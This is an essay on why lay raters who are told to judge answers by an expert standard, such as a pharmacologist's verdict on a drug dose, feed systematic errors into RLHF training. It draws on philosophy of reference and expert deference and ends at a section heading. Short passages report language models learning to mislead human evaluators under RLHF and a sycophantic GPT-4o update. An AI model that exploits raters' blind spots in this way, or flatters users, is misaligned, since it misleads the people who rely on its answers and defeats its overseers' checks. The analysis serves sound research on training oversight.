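# Referring to expert correctness without being able to recognise it

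## What a rater is asked to do, and how the answers train a model

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the one she thinks is better, and the company uses many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Some questions are in fields the rater has never studied. The company can still tell her to apply the standard of experts in those fields, and she can sincerely try.

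Suppose a rater with no medical training is comparing two answers to a question about how much of a certain drug a patient with failing kidneys should take. Answer A gives the usual adult dose, briefly and confidently. Answer B gives half that dose and explains that failing kidneys clear this drug slowly. Her employer has told her to choose the answer that a pharmacologist, a specialist in how drugs act in the body, would call correct. A pharmacologist would choose B. She reads both answers twice and chooses A, which is clearer and matches the dose on a leaflet she remembers.

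The rater was careful and read the instruction correctly. If a pharmacologist had said "B", she would have changed her mark at once.

### Four things the rater may have

Knowing what "correct" means here involves four different things, and a rater can have some of them without the others.

The rater can use the word "correct" to refer to the expert standard, meaning what competent specialists in a field would count as a correct answer. By "the correct dose" she means the dose that pharmacology supports, even if a different dose sounds right to her. This is called semantic deference, which means using a word with the meaning it has among people who know the subject, however poorly one understands it oneself. Theories of reference explain how this is possible.

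She is also willing to adopt the expert's view. Taking experts' judgements on a question as one's own is called epistemic deference, and philosophers have tried to state formally what it requires. A person can understand a reference to expert judgement without being willing to defer to it. For example, someone who distrusts doctors may understand "what a pharmacologist would call correct" and still refuse to take the dose.

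The rater lacks access, meaning she cannot see the expert's actual verdict on the case in hand. She also lacks recognition, the ability to tell whether an answer meets the standard. A clerk who marks pharmacology exams from an answer key has access but not recognition. A pharmacologist working alone can recognise a correct answer without seeing anyone else's verdict. Recognition comes in degrees, and even the rater could reject a dose of two kilograms or an answer that contradicts itself. If she looks the drug up in a dosing table, she gets partial access, because the table records experts' verdicts on kinds of patient. She must still work out which row this patient belongs in, and that takes some of the skill she lacks.

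So the rater can fully refer to the expert standard and be fully willing to defer to it without having access to it or being able to recognise what meets it. Only her mark is used to train the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the usual format of the record as the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. There is no field for what the rater meant by "correct". If a second rater ignores the instruction and picks A because she likes the tone, her record is identical to the first rater's.

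### What raters are told in practice

Some instructions do name an expert standard. Google (2025) tells the people who rate web pages for its search engine to give the lowest rating to health advice that contradicts "well-established expert consensus" and could cause serious harm. Google explains the phrase as what authorities in the relevant field widely agree on. Raters who are unsure should look for trustworthy sources and the experts' consensus, as far as the task time allows. Google's examples are claims that lemons cure cancer and that lottery tickets are a guaranteed way to save for retirement. Almost any adult can recognise those claims as false, but many could not tell whether a drug dose had been wrongly adjusted for kidney function. An earlier edition of the instructions, *General Guidelines* (2024), lists experience of the web "as an ordinary user", thorough knowledge of the guidelines,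 and practice as what a rater needs to judge page quality successfully, but does not list medical knowledge. These instructions are for judging web search, however, and Google uses the ratings to measure and improve search results.

Raters of AI answers have worked under comparable conditions. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors evaluated Google's Gemini model. According to the report, contractors had been free to skip prompts far outside their expertise, but new guidance told them not to skip prompts needing "specialized domain knowledge". They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the background. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but,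 in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. The episode is evidence that people rate answers they cannot fully judge, but not that Google trained Gemini on those ratings.

Companies seldom say what a rater's judgement is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about some fact, or they may hold a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system should behave. Coyne's example of the second role is judging whether a model is right about a medication dose. His account implies that designers should pick raters for such questions based on their knowledge of the field.

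Actual instructions are often vaguer than the drug-dose instruction. OpenAI told the raters for its 2022 model InstructGPT to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater given those words cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own view or the community's. The drug-dose instruction specifies its standard exactly, and rewording it would not help the rater.

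Checking a rater's work may not help much either. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's prospective raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Coyne observes that a model's designers have no advantage over the raters on drug doses. Agreement between them about a dose would show only that lay people share an opinion, not that the dose is correct.

The obvious remedy is to hire pharmacologists, and companies are increasingly hiring specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Using specialists for every question in a field removes much of the difficulty in that field, but it is expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the price of an ordinary human comparison at $2 to $5 and the size of a finished dataset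 at 100,000 to 500,000 pairs; at $400 an hour, five minutes of a lawyer's time costs about $33. Specialists are also lay people outside their specialty, and some of the judgements used to train models come from people nobody selected for expertise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users as one of its training signals.

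### From marks to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model already trained to predict text on a very large body of writing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a preliminary stage in which engineers fine-tune this model on examples of good responses. Coyne divides the rest of the process into four steps: rating, pooling, fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning.

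The model produces several responses to each prompt, and raters rank or compare them. Some projects ask for a score, say from 1 to 7. Choosing between two responses is simpler but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, it can hide how strong a preference is. A rater who is certain that A is better records the same choice as one who picks A but is nearly guessing. Designers don't always consider the rater's competence when they choose the comparisons. In the original version of the method, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), engineers trained several reward models and sent people the comparisons on which those models disagreed most.

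If several people rate the same pair, the designers combine their ratings, for instance by majority vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a procedure in which three people judge each pair and the designers discard pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so the designers keep only the pairs on which all three people agree.

Keeping only unanimous verdicts works well against random noise but badly against systematic error, a mistake that follows a pattern a model can learn, such as a general preference for the familiar adult dose. This is because pooling amplifies whichever way the raters already lean. Suppose the reduced dose is correct and each of three raters, judging independently, has a 40% chance of choosing it. All three choose it 6.4% of the time, and all three choose the usual dose 21.6% of the time. About 77% of the unanimous verdicts are then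 wrong, compared with 60% of single verdicts. If each rater were instead right 60% of the time, the same filter would raise the share of correct verdicts to about 77%.

**Fitting a reward model.** People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgements. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption ties these numbers to choices as follows:

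$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 80% of raters prefer the usual dose to the reduced one, the best-fitting scores put the usual dose ahead by about 1.4 points. A reward model that produces this lead is working correctly, because it is trained to predict what raters prefer.

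**Reinforcement learning.** The language model now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the reward-modelling stage as turning people's comparisons into a learned objective, which the language model is then trained to meet. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, drop the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, so the model still learns from the raters' judgements.

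Real training is more complicated than these four steps. OpenAI describes combining many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The training signal, meaning the scores or preferences a system is trained to raise, is then a weighted mixture, and the drug-dose mark is one small part of it.

Other models also do some of the rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports 85% to 90% agreement between a model judge and human raters, at a tenth of the cost. A judge that agreed perfectly with lay raters would also choose answer A. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset in which people label a carefully verified core, language models guided by those labels produce more, and reward models then select further data without additional human supervision, so a few human labels can influence many comparisons.

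### Correctness, judgement and score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use separate symbols for three quantities that people tend to lump together as "reward". $R^*$ is what the designers want, such as the correctness of an answer. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the judgement people give, typically one person working under a time limit. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the cheap automatic substitute used in training, usually the reward model's score. To find $R^*$, researchers typically need several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale.

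| Quantity | Who or what supplies it | Answer A (usual dose) | Answer B (half dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True correctness, $R^*$ | Pharmacologists with time to check | 0 | 1 |
| Rater's judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$ | The lay rater | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model's score, $R^{\text{train}}$ | A model fitted to many raters' marks | 1.4 | 0 |

The scores in the bottom row come from the 80% example, and only the difference between them matters. "True correctness" means correctness by the expert standard, which is the intended target, or the property the designers want the training signal to track. The possibility that pharmacologists are also wrong is a separate problem.

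The table shows two gaps that call for different remedies. The reward model may predict raters badly, and more ratings will usually help with that. The rater may also depart from the pharmacologist, in which case more ratings of the same kind will only make the reward model reproduce the rater's mistake more precisely. This second gap is also harder to notice. Wen and colleagues point out that when a model exploits a flaw in the reward model alone, people can recognise the bad output and reject it. If the flaw is in their own judgement, they can approve the output every time they read it. Formal models specify the conditions under which training on such judgements must miss its target.

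Judging how much this matters in practice requires several kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can establish what the rater's words refer to and what deferring would require of her, but not how often raters err. A mathematical model can show what training would do given some pattern of error, but researchers still have to find out whether raters err in that pattern. Studies in which lay people and experts judge the same answers measure the distance between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$ directly. They can provide a useful figure, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. But unless someone trains a model on the judgements, such a study cannot show whether a model would learn to exploit them.

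Researchers can answer that with training experiments if they have an answer key that the raters lack. This tends to limit the experiments to tasks where somebody already knows the answer. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts with some form of help try to get expert-level results from a model, and experts check what they produce. These experiments test whether the help can make up for a rater's inability to recognise correct answers on her own.

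The last body of evidence concerns the model. The rater's mark doesn't record what she meant by it, but the text the model learned from before anyone rated its answers may well include a good deal of pharmacology. Experiments can test whether training on her marks leads the model to use that knowledge or to predict what she will approve instead.

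## How a word can refer to a standard its user cannot apply

The rater who marked the usual dose "correct" used the word to mean the dose that pharmacology supports, which is why her mark was wrong. How she could mean this needs explaining, because she knew nothing that would distinguish the right dose from the wrong one. A long-standing principle in the philosophy of mind, which Gareth Evans named after Bertrand Russell, holds that nobody can think about a thing without being able to identify it. According to O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts*, the principle requires the thinker to know a description that fits the thing or be able to recognise it. If every word worked that way, the rater could not have got the dose wrong, because she would not have been thinking about the correct dose.

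Largely because of examples in two papers from the 1970s, philosophers now widely accept that the people around a speaker help determine what her words refer to.

### Gold, elms and arthritis

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet when he used the words, "elm" applied to elms and "beech" to beeches, and he would have been mistaken if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm. Because the words had different extensions (the sets of things they apply to) even though his concepts were the same, something other than his concepts had to determine those extensions.

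Putnam's explanation was that a community divides the labour of using its words. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold has to learn the word, but only the testers have to learn the test. The community as a whole can recognise gold, and other speakers rely on the members who know how. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, whereas philosophers had tended to think of words as hammers, which one person can use. He thought some words, such as "chair", involve no division of labour, and guessed that every language has some that do.

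Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a man who misunderstands the word "arthritis" without knowing it. He has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, for example that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

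Burge then imagined the same man living the same life in a different community. His body, his pains and the words he hears are unchanged, but here doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. The man now has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody has taught him a word for it. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is talking about the wider group, and he is right. The two men are alike inside but think different things, so the difference must come from their surroundings.

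Burge's patient resembles the rater more than Putnam does, because the patient and the rater were both confident, whereas Putnam knew he could not tell elms from beeches. The patient also accepted his doctor's correction. If "arthritis" had meant whatever ailment he had in mind, the doctor would have had nothing to correct. Likewise, if the rater had meant "persuasive to me" by "correct", a pharmacologist who told her the answer was B would only have been changing the subject.

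### Whatever the expert means by it

These examples suggest that a speaker can borrow a meaning she doesn't grasp, but they don't explain how the borrowed meaning gets into her thoughts. Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, defended and revised a mechanism he had proposed in 1997, which he called the deferential operator and wrote as $R_x(\sigma)$. Here $\sigma$ is a word and $x$ is the person or community the speaker relies on. Informally, her concept is "whatever $x$ means by $\sigma$". What the concept contributes to her thought is then the expert's own meaning:

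$$\text{content of } R_x(\sigma) \;=\; \text{content that } \sigma \text{ has for } x$$

The mechanism depends on the distinction between a word's content, which is what it stands for, and its character, which is the rule that determines the content in a given situation. The rule for "I" is that it stands for whoever is speaking. When a doctor tells a patient "You have arthritis" and she goes home and says "I have arthritis", "you" and "I" follow different rules but pick out the same woman. Recanati held that "arthritis" works similarly here. The patient's rule is "what the doctor calls arthritis", and the doctor's rule is different, but both are thinking about arthritis.

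O'Madagain raises three objections to accounts of this kind. First, people who say that narcolepsy is a disease of the nose would deny that they were thinking about the word "narcolepsy". Second, young children can believe that electricity is dangerous before they have any concept of meaning or reference. Third, if a lay person and an expert can share a thought, it seems the expert must be thinking of narcolepsy as "whatever I mean by 'narcolepsy'", which is absurd. Recanati's distinction deals fairly well with the first and third objections, because the word is mentioned only in the rule and is not part of what the thought is about. It deals less well with the second, because children still have to follow the rule somehow. In his 2000 paper, Recanati moved towards the view that a public word has the deferential rule built in, so that a learner acquires the rule just by picking up the word.

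In *Reply to Frapolli*, Recanati (2004) later distinguished a pupil who knowingly repeats her teacher's word "synecdoche" from someone who has only half mastered a word and hasn't noticed. Both defer, but the pupil relies on a particular person in front of her, while the other speaker relies on the practice of the whole community, which is more stable. Recanati accepted that a speaker who defers as the pupil does is not in control of what she is saying.

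An instruction to choose "what a pharmacologist would call correct" states the deferential rule in ordinary words. A rater can understand it as she understands any description of a person's opinion, whether or not there is a special operator in her mind. A philosopher who rejects Recanati's theory of everyday vocabulary can therefore still agree that this instruction refers to the expert standard. The theory matters more when the instruction is simply "choose the correct answer", without mentioning experts.

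### When the teacher is wrong

Borrowing a word's meaning from one person causes trouble if that person is mistaken. *Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns, 2020) retells a short dialogue that the philosopher Andrew Woodfield used in 2000 to show this. A boy called Alf has learned the word "synecdoche" from a schoolteacher. A synecdoche names a whole by one of its parts, as in "all hands on deck". The teacher wrongly uses the word for metonymy in general, which names a thing by something closely connected with it, as "the crown" names a monarch. Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A linguist replies that it contains plenty of figures of speech but very few synecdoches, and Alf accepts this.

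What the two of them have said depends on whose meaning Alf borrows.

| Speaker and claim | If Alf borrows from the nearest expert | If Alf borrows from rhetoric as a field |
|---|---|---|
| Alf: Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches | It is full of metonymies | It is full of synecdoches |
| Linguist: it is not | It is not full of synecdoches | It is not full of synecdoches |
| Alf: I accept that it is not | It is not full of synecdoches | It is not full of synecdoches |

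In the middle column, Alf and the linguist never disagree. Alf first makes a claim about metonymies, which may well be true. He then switches experts and makes a claim about synecdoches that doesn't contradict the first. Yet anyone listening would say that Alf had been wrong and had changed his mind.

Thuns takes up a repair that Philippe De Brabanter and colleagues offered in 2005. They separated semantic deference from epistemic deference and gave each a different target. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses a woman's arthritis because he is good at spotting the symptoms, but holds many false beliefs about the disease. When she takes his word that she has it, she defers to him epistemically. But when she tells friends about her arthritis, she means the disease that medicine describes, even if he is the only person who has ever told her about it. She defers semantically to medicine as a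 whole. Alf likewise trusted first his teacher and then the linguist about Cicero, but meant the same thing by "synecdoche" throughout.

Epistemic deference does not require words. Thuns borrows an example in which someone hunting deer follows a silent hunter who can read the tracks.

The repair also gives the right result in the case of the leaflet the rater remembered and trusted. If the leaflet had supplied her meaning of "correct", her mark would have been true, because answer A matched the leaflet. It was false because she was using the leaflet as evidence about something else. The same holds if a company hires one pharmacologist to write an answer key and the pharmacologist makes a mistake. Raters who follow the mistake will mark wrongly by the standard that they and the pharmacologist have in mind.

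### Knowing a word and applying it

The philosopher Diego Marconi's *Lexical Competence* (1997) helps explain how someone can understand a phrase she can't apply. It distinguishes two kinds of competence with a word. Inferential competence connects words with other words. A person uses it to give a definition, find a synonym or see what follows from a sentence. Referential competence connects words with things, as when someone names an object she sees or fetches the right one on request. A speaker can have a lot of inferential competence and very little referential competence. Putnam knew that elms are deciduous trees and could have drawn conclusions from that, but he could not have picked one out in a park.

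The rater has a fair amount of inferential competence with the phrase "the correct dose for this patient". She knows that if half the usual dose is correct, then the usual dose is not, and that a correct dose should not poison the patient. But she cannot work out from this how many milligrams the correct dose is.

By ordinary standards she still understands the phrase. Communities expect more of speakers for some words than for others. Recanati quotes Putnam's observation that English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches. Nobody expects an adult without medical training to be able to work out a dose for failing kidneys before talking about one.

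Her case differs from Burge's, though, in a way that matters to anyone writing guidelines for raters. As Burge remarks, any dictionary could have corrected his patient, and one sentence about joints was enough. The rater has no comparable misunderstanding of "correct" or "dose". She lacks knowledge of pharmacology, which no definition in her instructions could supply.

### Whether reference needs deference at all

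Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that a speaker's readiness to defer does not help determine what a word refers to, though so far it has seemed to. They point out that the word "deference" appears in neither Putnam's paper nor Burge's. On their reading, Putnam claimed only that people may have to rely on others to find out whether something is gold. Burge's argument requires a community in which "arthritis" has a different meaning, whether or not experts gave it that meaning.

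Their main argument relies on examples of people who refer without deferring to the right experts. Some people defer to the wrong experts because they believe that religious gurus are the real authorities on arthritis. Others know who the experts are but refuse to defer to them because they see experts as part of a repressive system. Some subjects, such as tallness, have no experts, and others could lose all of theirs. One of the authors was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, people would still have been able to talk about quotation.

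The strongest case is that of people who refuse to defer to experts. Someone who says that doctors are wrong about arthritis has to be talking about the same condition the doctors are, or the two would not disagree.

Cappelen and Deutsch also doubt that anyone can say which experts would count. A leading specialist in arthritis may speak only Mandarin and have no influence on an English word. Another may speak English as a second language and misuse "arthritis" despite knowing the disease thoroughly. If the relevant experts are those who use the English word correctly, correct use must exist before anyone defers to them.

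Cappelen and Deutsch also reject a weaker requirement, which they find in Saul Kripke's work, that a speaker must at least intend to use a word as others use it. Their counterexample is Alfred, an anarchist who has trained himself never to form such intentions. When he complains that his neighbours' baby, Alpha, cries at night, he is plainly talking about the baby. Someone might object that deference shows in behaviour, not in what people say about themselves. Cappelen and Deutsch respond by stipulating that Alfred avoids that behaviour too, whatever it turns out to be. This is less convincing, because it is hard to say what would make a man a speaker of English if he never gave any weight to how others use words. Their positive view is that causal and historical links between speakers sustain a shared meaning, and they don't think anyone can state exact conditions for this.

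Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination*, describe such links in more detail with what they call the binding model, which starts from the connections between uses of a word. Memory connects a person's thoughts over time, and conversation connects her thoughts with other people's. The connected uses form a tradition, and reference normally belongs to the tradition as a whole. The Schroeters reject the view that each speaker has her own rule for fixing a word's reference, with deference written into the rule. On that view, two people share a concept only if their rules match exactly, which requires that they would trust the same authorities in every imaginable society, and hardly any two people would. When a guru says "Doctors are not experts on arthritis", Burge's patient immediately takes this as a claim about the disease he has been talking about,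 without checking whether he and the guru trust the same people.

The Schroeters present the binding model as promising but with open problems. They have not specified exactly which connections matter, and they allow that a long-lasting confusion can shift a word to a new reference, as happened with "Madagascar". Still, the model fits the way designers use ratings. When three raters judge the same pair of answers, designers pool their votes as answers to one question, and the model explains how those votes can be about the same thing even if the raters have quite different ideas of who is a medical authority.

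All these philosophers agree that a person can refer to something she cannot recognise. Cappelen and Deutsch call this as close to uncontroversial as anything in the subject. Even the Schroeters' internalist opponents, who hold that a speaker's own dispositions fix what her words refer to, accept the elm case and try to explain it with a deferential rule. The philosophers disagree about what secures the reference. A rater who distrusts pharmacologists, or has never thought about them, can therefore mean the correct dose just as well as one who admires them.

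### A word that nobody can apply

Putnam's account of "gold" assumes that somebody can recognise gold. Woodfield considers a term that nobody understands. The members of a religious sect believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon were "alpha-enlightened" beings. They all defer to someone else about what this means, but even the guru doesn't understand it.

Recanati concludes that the word has no content. Under his Groundedness Thesis, a deferential use of a word works only if someone at the end of the chain uses the word without deferring. If every English speaker deferred to others about "elm", as Putnam did, the word would denote no particular kind of tree. The members of the sect have a rule for their word, "whatever the guru means by it", but the rule does not give the word any content.

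Woodfield objected that real chains of deference need not end. Scientists studying a disease may defer to one another in a circle, each on a different point. Recanati replied that the scientists are deferring about the disease's hidden nature, and can still point to ordinary cases of it. This seems to answer the objection, because groundedness requires only somebody who can pick out ordinary examples, as most people can with water.

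Thuns raises a deeper objection. Any single expert may be mistaken, so the chain of deference has to end in the community of experts. But the whole community may be mistaken too, as it was when it took fire to be an element. A defender of the thesis would have to say that speakers defer to ideal future experts who have got everything right. Today's meanings would then depend on an understanding that nobody has and perhaps nobody ever will have. Thuns finds this unacceptable and rejects the thesis.

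Thuns suggests instead that many words have no fully settled extension, and that people fail to notice because they read later decisions back into earlier usage. Suppose eighteenth-century fishermen had come across a very large fish that looked like a whale and called it one. Biologists might later say it had never been a whale. Thuns thinks it was one in the fishermen's English, and that the word's extension later changed.

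Rejecting the Groundedness Thesis doesn't give "alpha-enlightened" a meaning, however. A comparison with "water" suggests what is missing. In Putnam's example, no chemist in 1750 could have distinguished water from a liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition. "Water" still referred to H₂O, because speakers had samples and used the word for the same liquid as the samples. "Same liquid" pointed to a kind of sameness that chemists could later investigate. The sect also has samples, two men, but they had many things in common, such as having followers and being killed, and nothing in the sect's use of the word settles which of these features matters. So a word can apparently refer to something no one can recognise, provided that its use leaves something for an investigation to find.

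### "Correct" in a field without experts

An instruction to choose the correct answer can run into several versions of this problem, with different consequences for the rater.

If nobody has tested a new drug in patients with failing kidneys, there is probably still a dose that would treat such a patient without harm. "The correct dose" refers to that dose, just as "water" referred to H2O in 1750, before anyone knew its composition. But "the dose a pharmacologist would call correct" may refer to nothing yet, because an honest pharmacologist would say that nobody knows. If the whole profession is mistaken, that phrase refers to the dose pharmacologists wrongly recommend, while "the correct dose" still refers to the one that works. Designers who check raters' marks against pharmacologists' answers are measuring agreement with pharmacologists, whichever phrase is in the instructions.

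In other fields, specialists have not agreed what the central words mean. Thuns calls words such as "justice" and "democracy" polemical terms, and describes the standard behind them as a promise of future agreement. If a rater has to choose the correct answer to whether a certain tax is just, there may be no settled standard for judging her choice. A reward model can still be fitted to such choices, and it will learn whichever opinion is common among the raters. Researchers can measure how far specialists disagree in fields like medicine.

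Thuns doubts that there is any community of experts for ordinary words such as "friend" and "soft". The lack of experts is harmless, because nearly everyone can apply these words. A rater comparing two replies for friendliness can recognise a friendly reply about as well as anybody.

The sect is the most troublesome case. Suppose its members are told to rate answers by choosing what the guru would call correct. The instruction refers to something, because the guru does give verdicts. Raters might learn to predict those verdicts and agree with one another almost perfectly, even though "alpha-enlightened" means nothing. Naming an authority gives raters a standard to match even if the authority knows nothing.

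### What this gives the rater

The rater therefore has to choose her authorities well, and she can understand the word "expert" without knowing how to do that. In Friend and Ludlow's (2003) dialogue *Disagreement and Deference*, a character named Harvey argues that a person must have grounds for following one authority over another, and that experts earn deference by winning arguments against rivals. Another character, Calliope, answers that they can earn it by results. For example, the professor stranded on *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy, built a radio out of coconuts, and his companions could see from this that he knew some science without hearing him debate anyone. Calliope's point is more useful to lay people, since anyone can hear whether a radio works. However, a rater who sees only two written answers has no such result to judge by.

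Naming the profession helps with this. It also prevents people from misunderstanding each other because they hold different views about what determines a word's meaning, a kind of misunderstanding that De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023) classify in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*. Asked whether a tomato is a fruit, one rater might defer to botanists and another to cooks. "What a botanist would call correct" makes botanists the standard for both. How much weight a person should then give an expert's opinion is a separate question, for which philosophers have proposed formal rules.

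O'Madagain asks what use a belief is to someone who can't apply one of the words in it. Suppose a neighbour tells you that artichokes cure arthritis, and all you know about artichokes is that they are a vegetable. You know enough to go to a grocer, who can show you which ones they are. If another neighbour tells you the same thing in Uzbek, which you don't speak, you can believe that what she said is true but not know what to do about it.

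The rater understands her instruction at least as well as you understood the first neighbour. She knows what kind of fact would settle the question and what kind of person to ask, but she usually has nobody to ask while she is marking answers. In his example of gold, Putnam thought that buyers and sellers could manage without being able to test it, provided that fakes were uncommon and an expert was easy to consult. Whether convincing wrong answers stay uncommon depends partly on what a model learns from the rater's marks.

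## What judging as experts would requires

Semantic deference gives a rater only the meaning of "correct" as the pharmacologist uses it. She can also resolve to hold the pharmacologist's opinion about the dose, whatever it is. This is epistemic deference, which philosophers have stated as a rule about probabilities. Following the rule doesn't help her mark the answer until she learns what the pharmacologist thinks.

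### Matching an expert's credence

A person's credence in a claim is how probable she takes it to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes a weather forecaster he trusts completely. Given that her credence in rain is 0.6, his is 0.6 too, and the same holds for any other number and any other claim about the weather. Elga calls this treating her as an expert, a term he adapts from the philosopher Haim Gaifman.

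For the rater, let $A$ be the claim that answer A is correct, $\pi$ her own credence and $P$ the pharmacologist's. The vertical bar means "given that":

$$\pi\big(A \mid P(A) = x\big) = x$$

This covers what she should think on the supposition that the pharmacologist has reached a particular verdict. To work out what she should think before she hears one, she averages over the verdicts she considers possible, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

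$$\pi(A) = \sum_x \pi\big(P(A)=x\big)\,\pi\big(A \mid P(A)=x\big) = \sum_x \pi\big(P(A)=x\big)\,x$$

The first step is a law of probability, and the second substitutes in the rule. The result is the rater's expectation of the pharmacologist's credence. So a rater who defers fully but has not yet heard from the expert is exactly as confident as she expects the expert to be.

Suppose she thinks the pharmacologist's credence in A is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Her own credence is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so she can only guess which answer to mark. If the pharmacologist tells her "0.9", her credence rises to 0.9 and she marks A. If she hears "0.1", it falls to 0.1 and she marks B. Either way, hearing the verdict raises her own estimate of the chance that her mark is right from 50% to 90%.

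The rater who remembered the leaflet was not undecided. Suppose her memory of it made her 80% sure that the pharmacologist would favour A.

| Chance she gives to the pharmacologist's credence in A being 0.9, not 0.1 | Her credence in A before the verdict | Her mark | Her credence in A after hearing "0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | Coin toss | 0.10 |
| 80% (the leaflet) | 0.74 | A | 0.10 |
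| 20% | 0.26 | B | 0.10 |

All three raters defer fully, yet they give different marks. The rule ties a rater's opinion about the dose to her opinion about the pharmacologist, but both opinions are her own, and either can be wrong. Someone who trusted the leaflet to the same degree without ever thinking of deferring would also have marked A.

Trying to think like a pharmacologist might still help the rater a little. For instance, it might remind her that doctors often lower doses for frail patients, and so change what she expects the pharmacologist to think. But this only reminds her of something she already knew about experts. If many raters remember the same leaflet, they share a systematic error, which pooling their marks does not remove.

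### Deferring less than completely

Elga thinks complete deference is seldom reasonable. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. A person should also be less than certain of her ability to pick good advisers. And sometimes she knows something the adviser doesn't. If Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds and the forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%, he should adopt the probability she would have if he told her. Elga calls an adviser he treats this way a guru.

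In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call the full rule Reflection and show that it fails for modest experts, who are less than certain that their own opinions deserve deference. For example, the best-informed pharmacologist may be only 70% sure that she is the best informed. A rater who supposes that this pharmacologist is the best informed must be 100% sure of it under that supposition, so the rater's opinion on that question cannot match the expert's.

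Ned Hall and others have defended a popular repair, which is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that someone could follow this rule while trusting an adviser who always favours the false possibility. In their example there are two possibilities, and the adviser gives only 20% to whichever one is true. Someone who is 50–50 between them satisfies the repaired rule. Her credence also equals her expectation of the adviser's, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. So although full deference implies this match, the match doesn't show that a person regards anyone as an expert.

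Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. You defer to someone if, for any decision, you would rather have it made with her probabilities than with your own, as if you had given her power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

$$E_\pi\big(X \mid E_P(X) \ge t\big) \ge t$$

Here $X$ is any quantity, $E_P$ is the expert's estimate of it and $E_\pi$ is yours. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, yours must then be at least $t$ too. The condition also implies that if you learn the expert's estimate is at most $t$, yours must be at most $t$. The two estimates need not be equal.

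The coin toss example changes little under this weaker condition. A rater who totally trusts the pharmacologist must have a credence of at least 0.9 after hearing "0.9" and at most 0.1 after hearing "0.1". If she thinks the two verdicts equally likely, her credence beforehand must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

The decision test also shows how much the rater loses by having nobody to ask. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which a person is 50–50 between two states of the world and must bet on one, winning or losing 1. An agent with the same goals would give the true state a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which state it was. The person's expected gain is 0 if they choose the bet themselves and 1 if they let the agent choose, because the agent would pick the true state in either case. The rater would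 gladly let such an agent choose her mark, but an instruction to judge as a pharmacologist would doesn't give her access to one.

### Taking an expert's word

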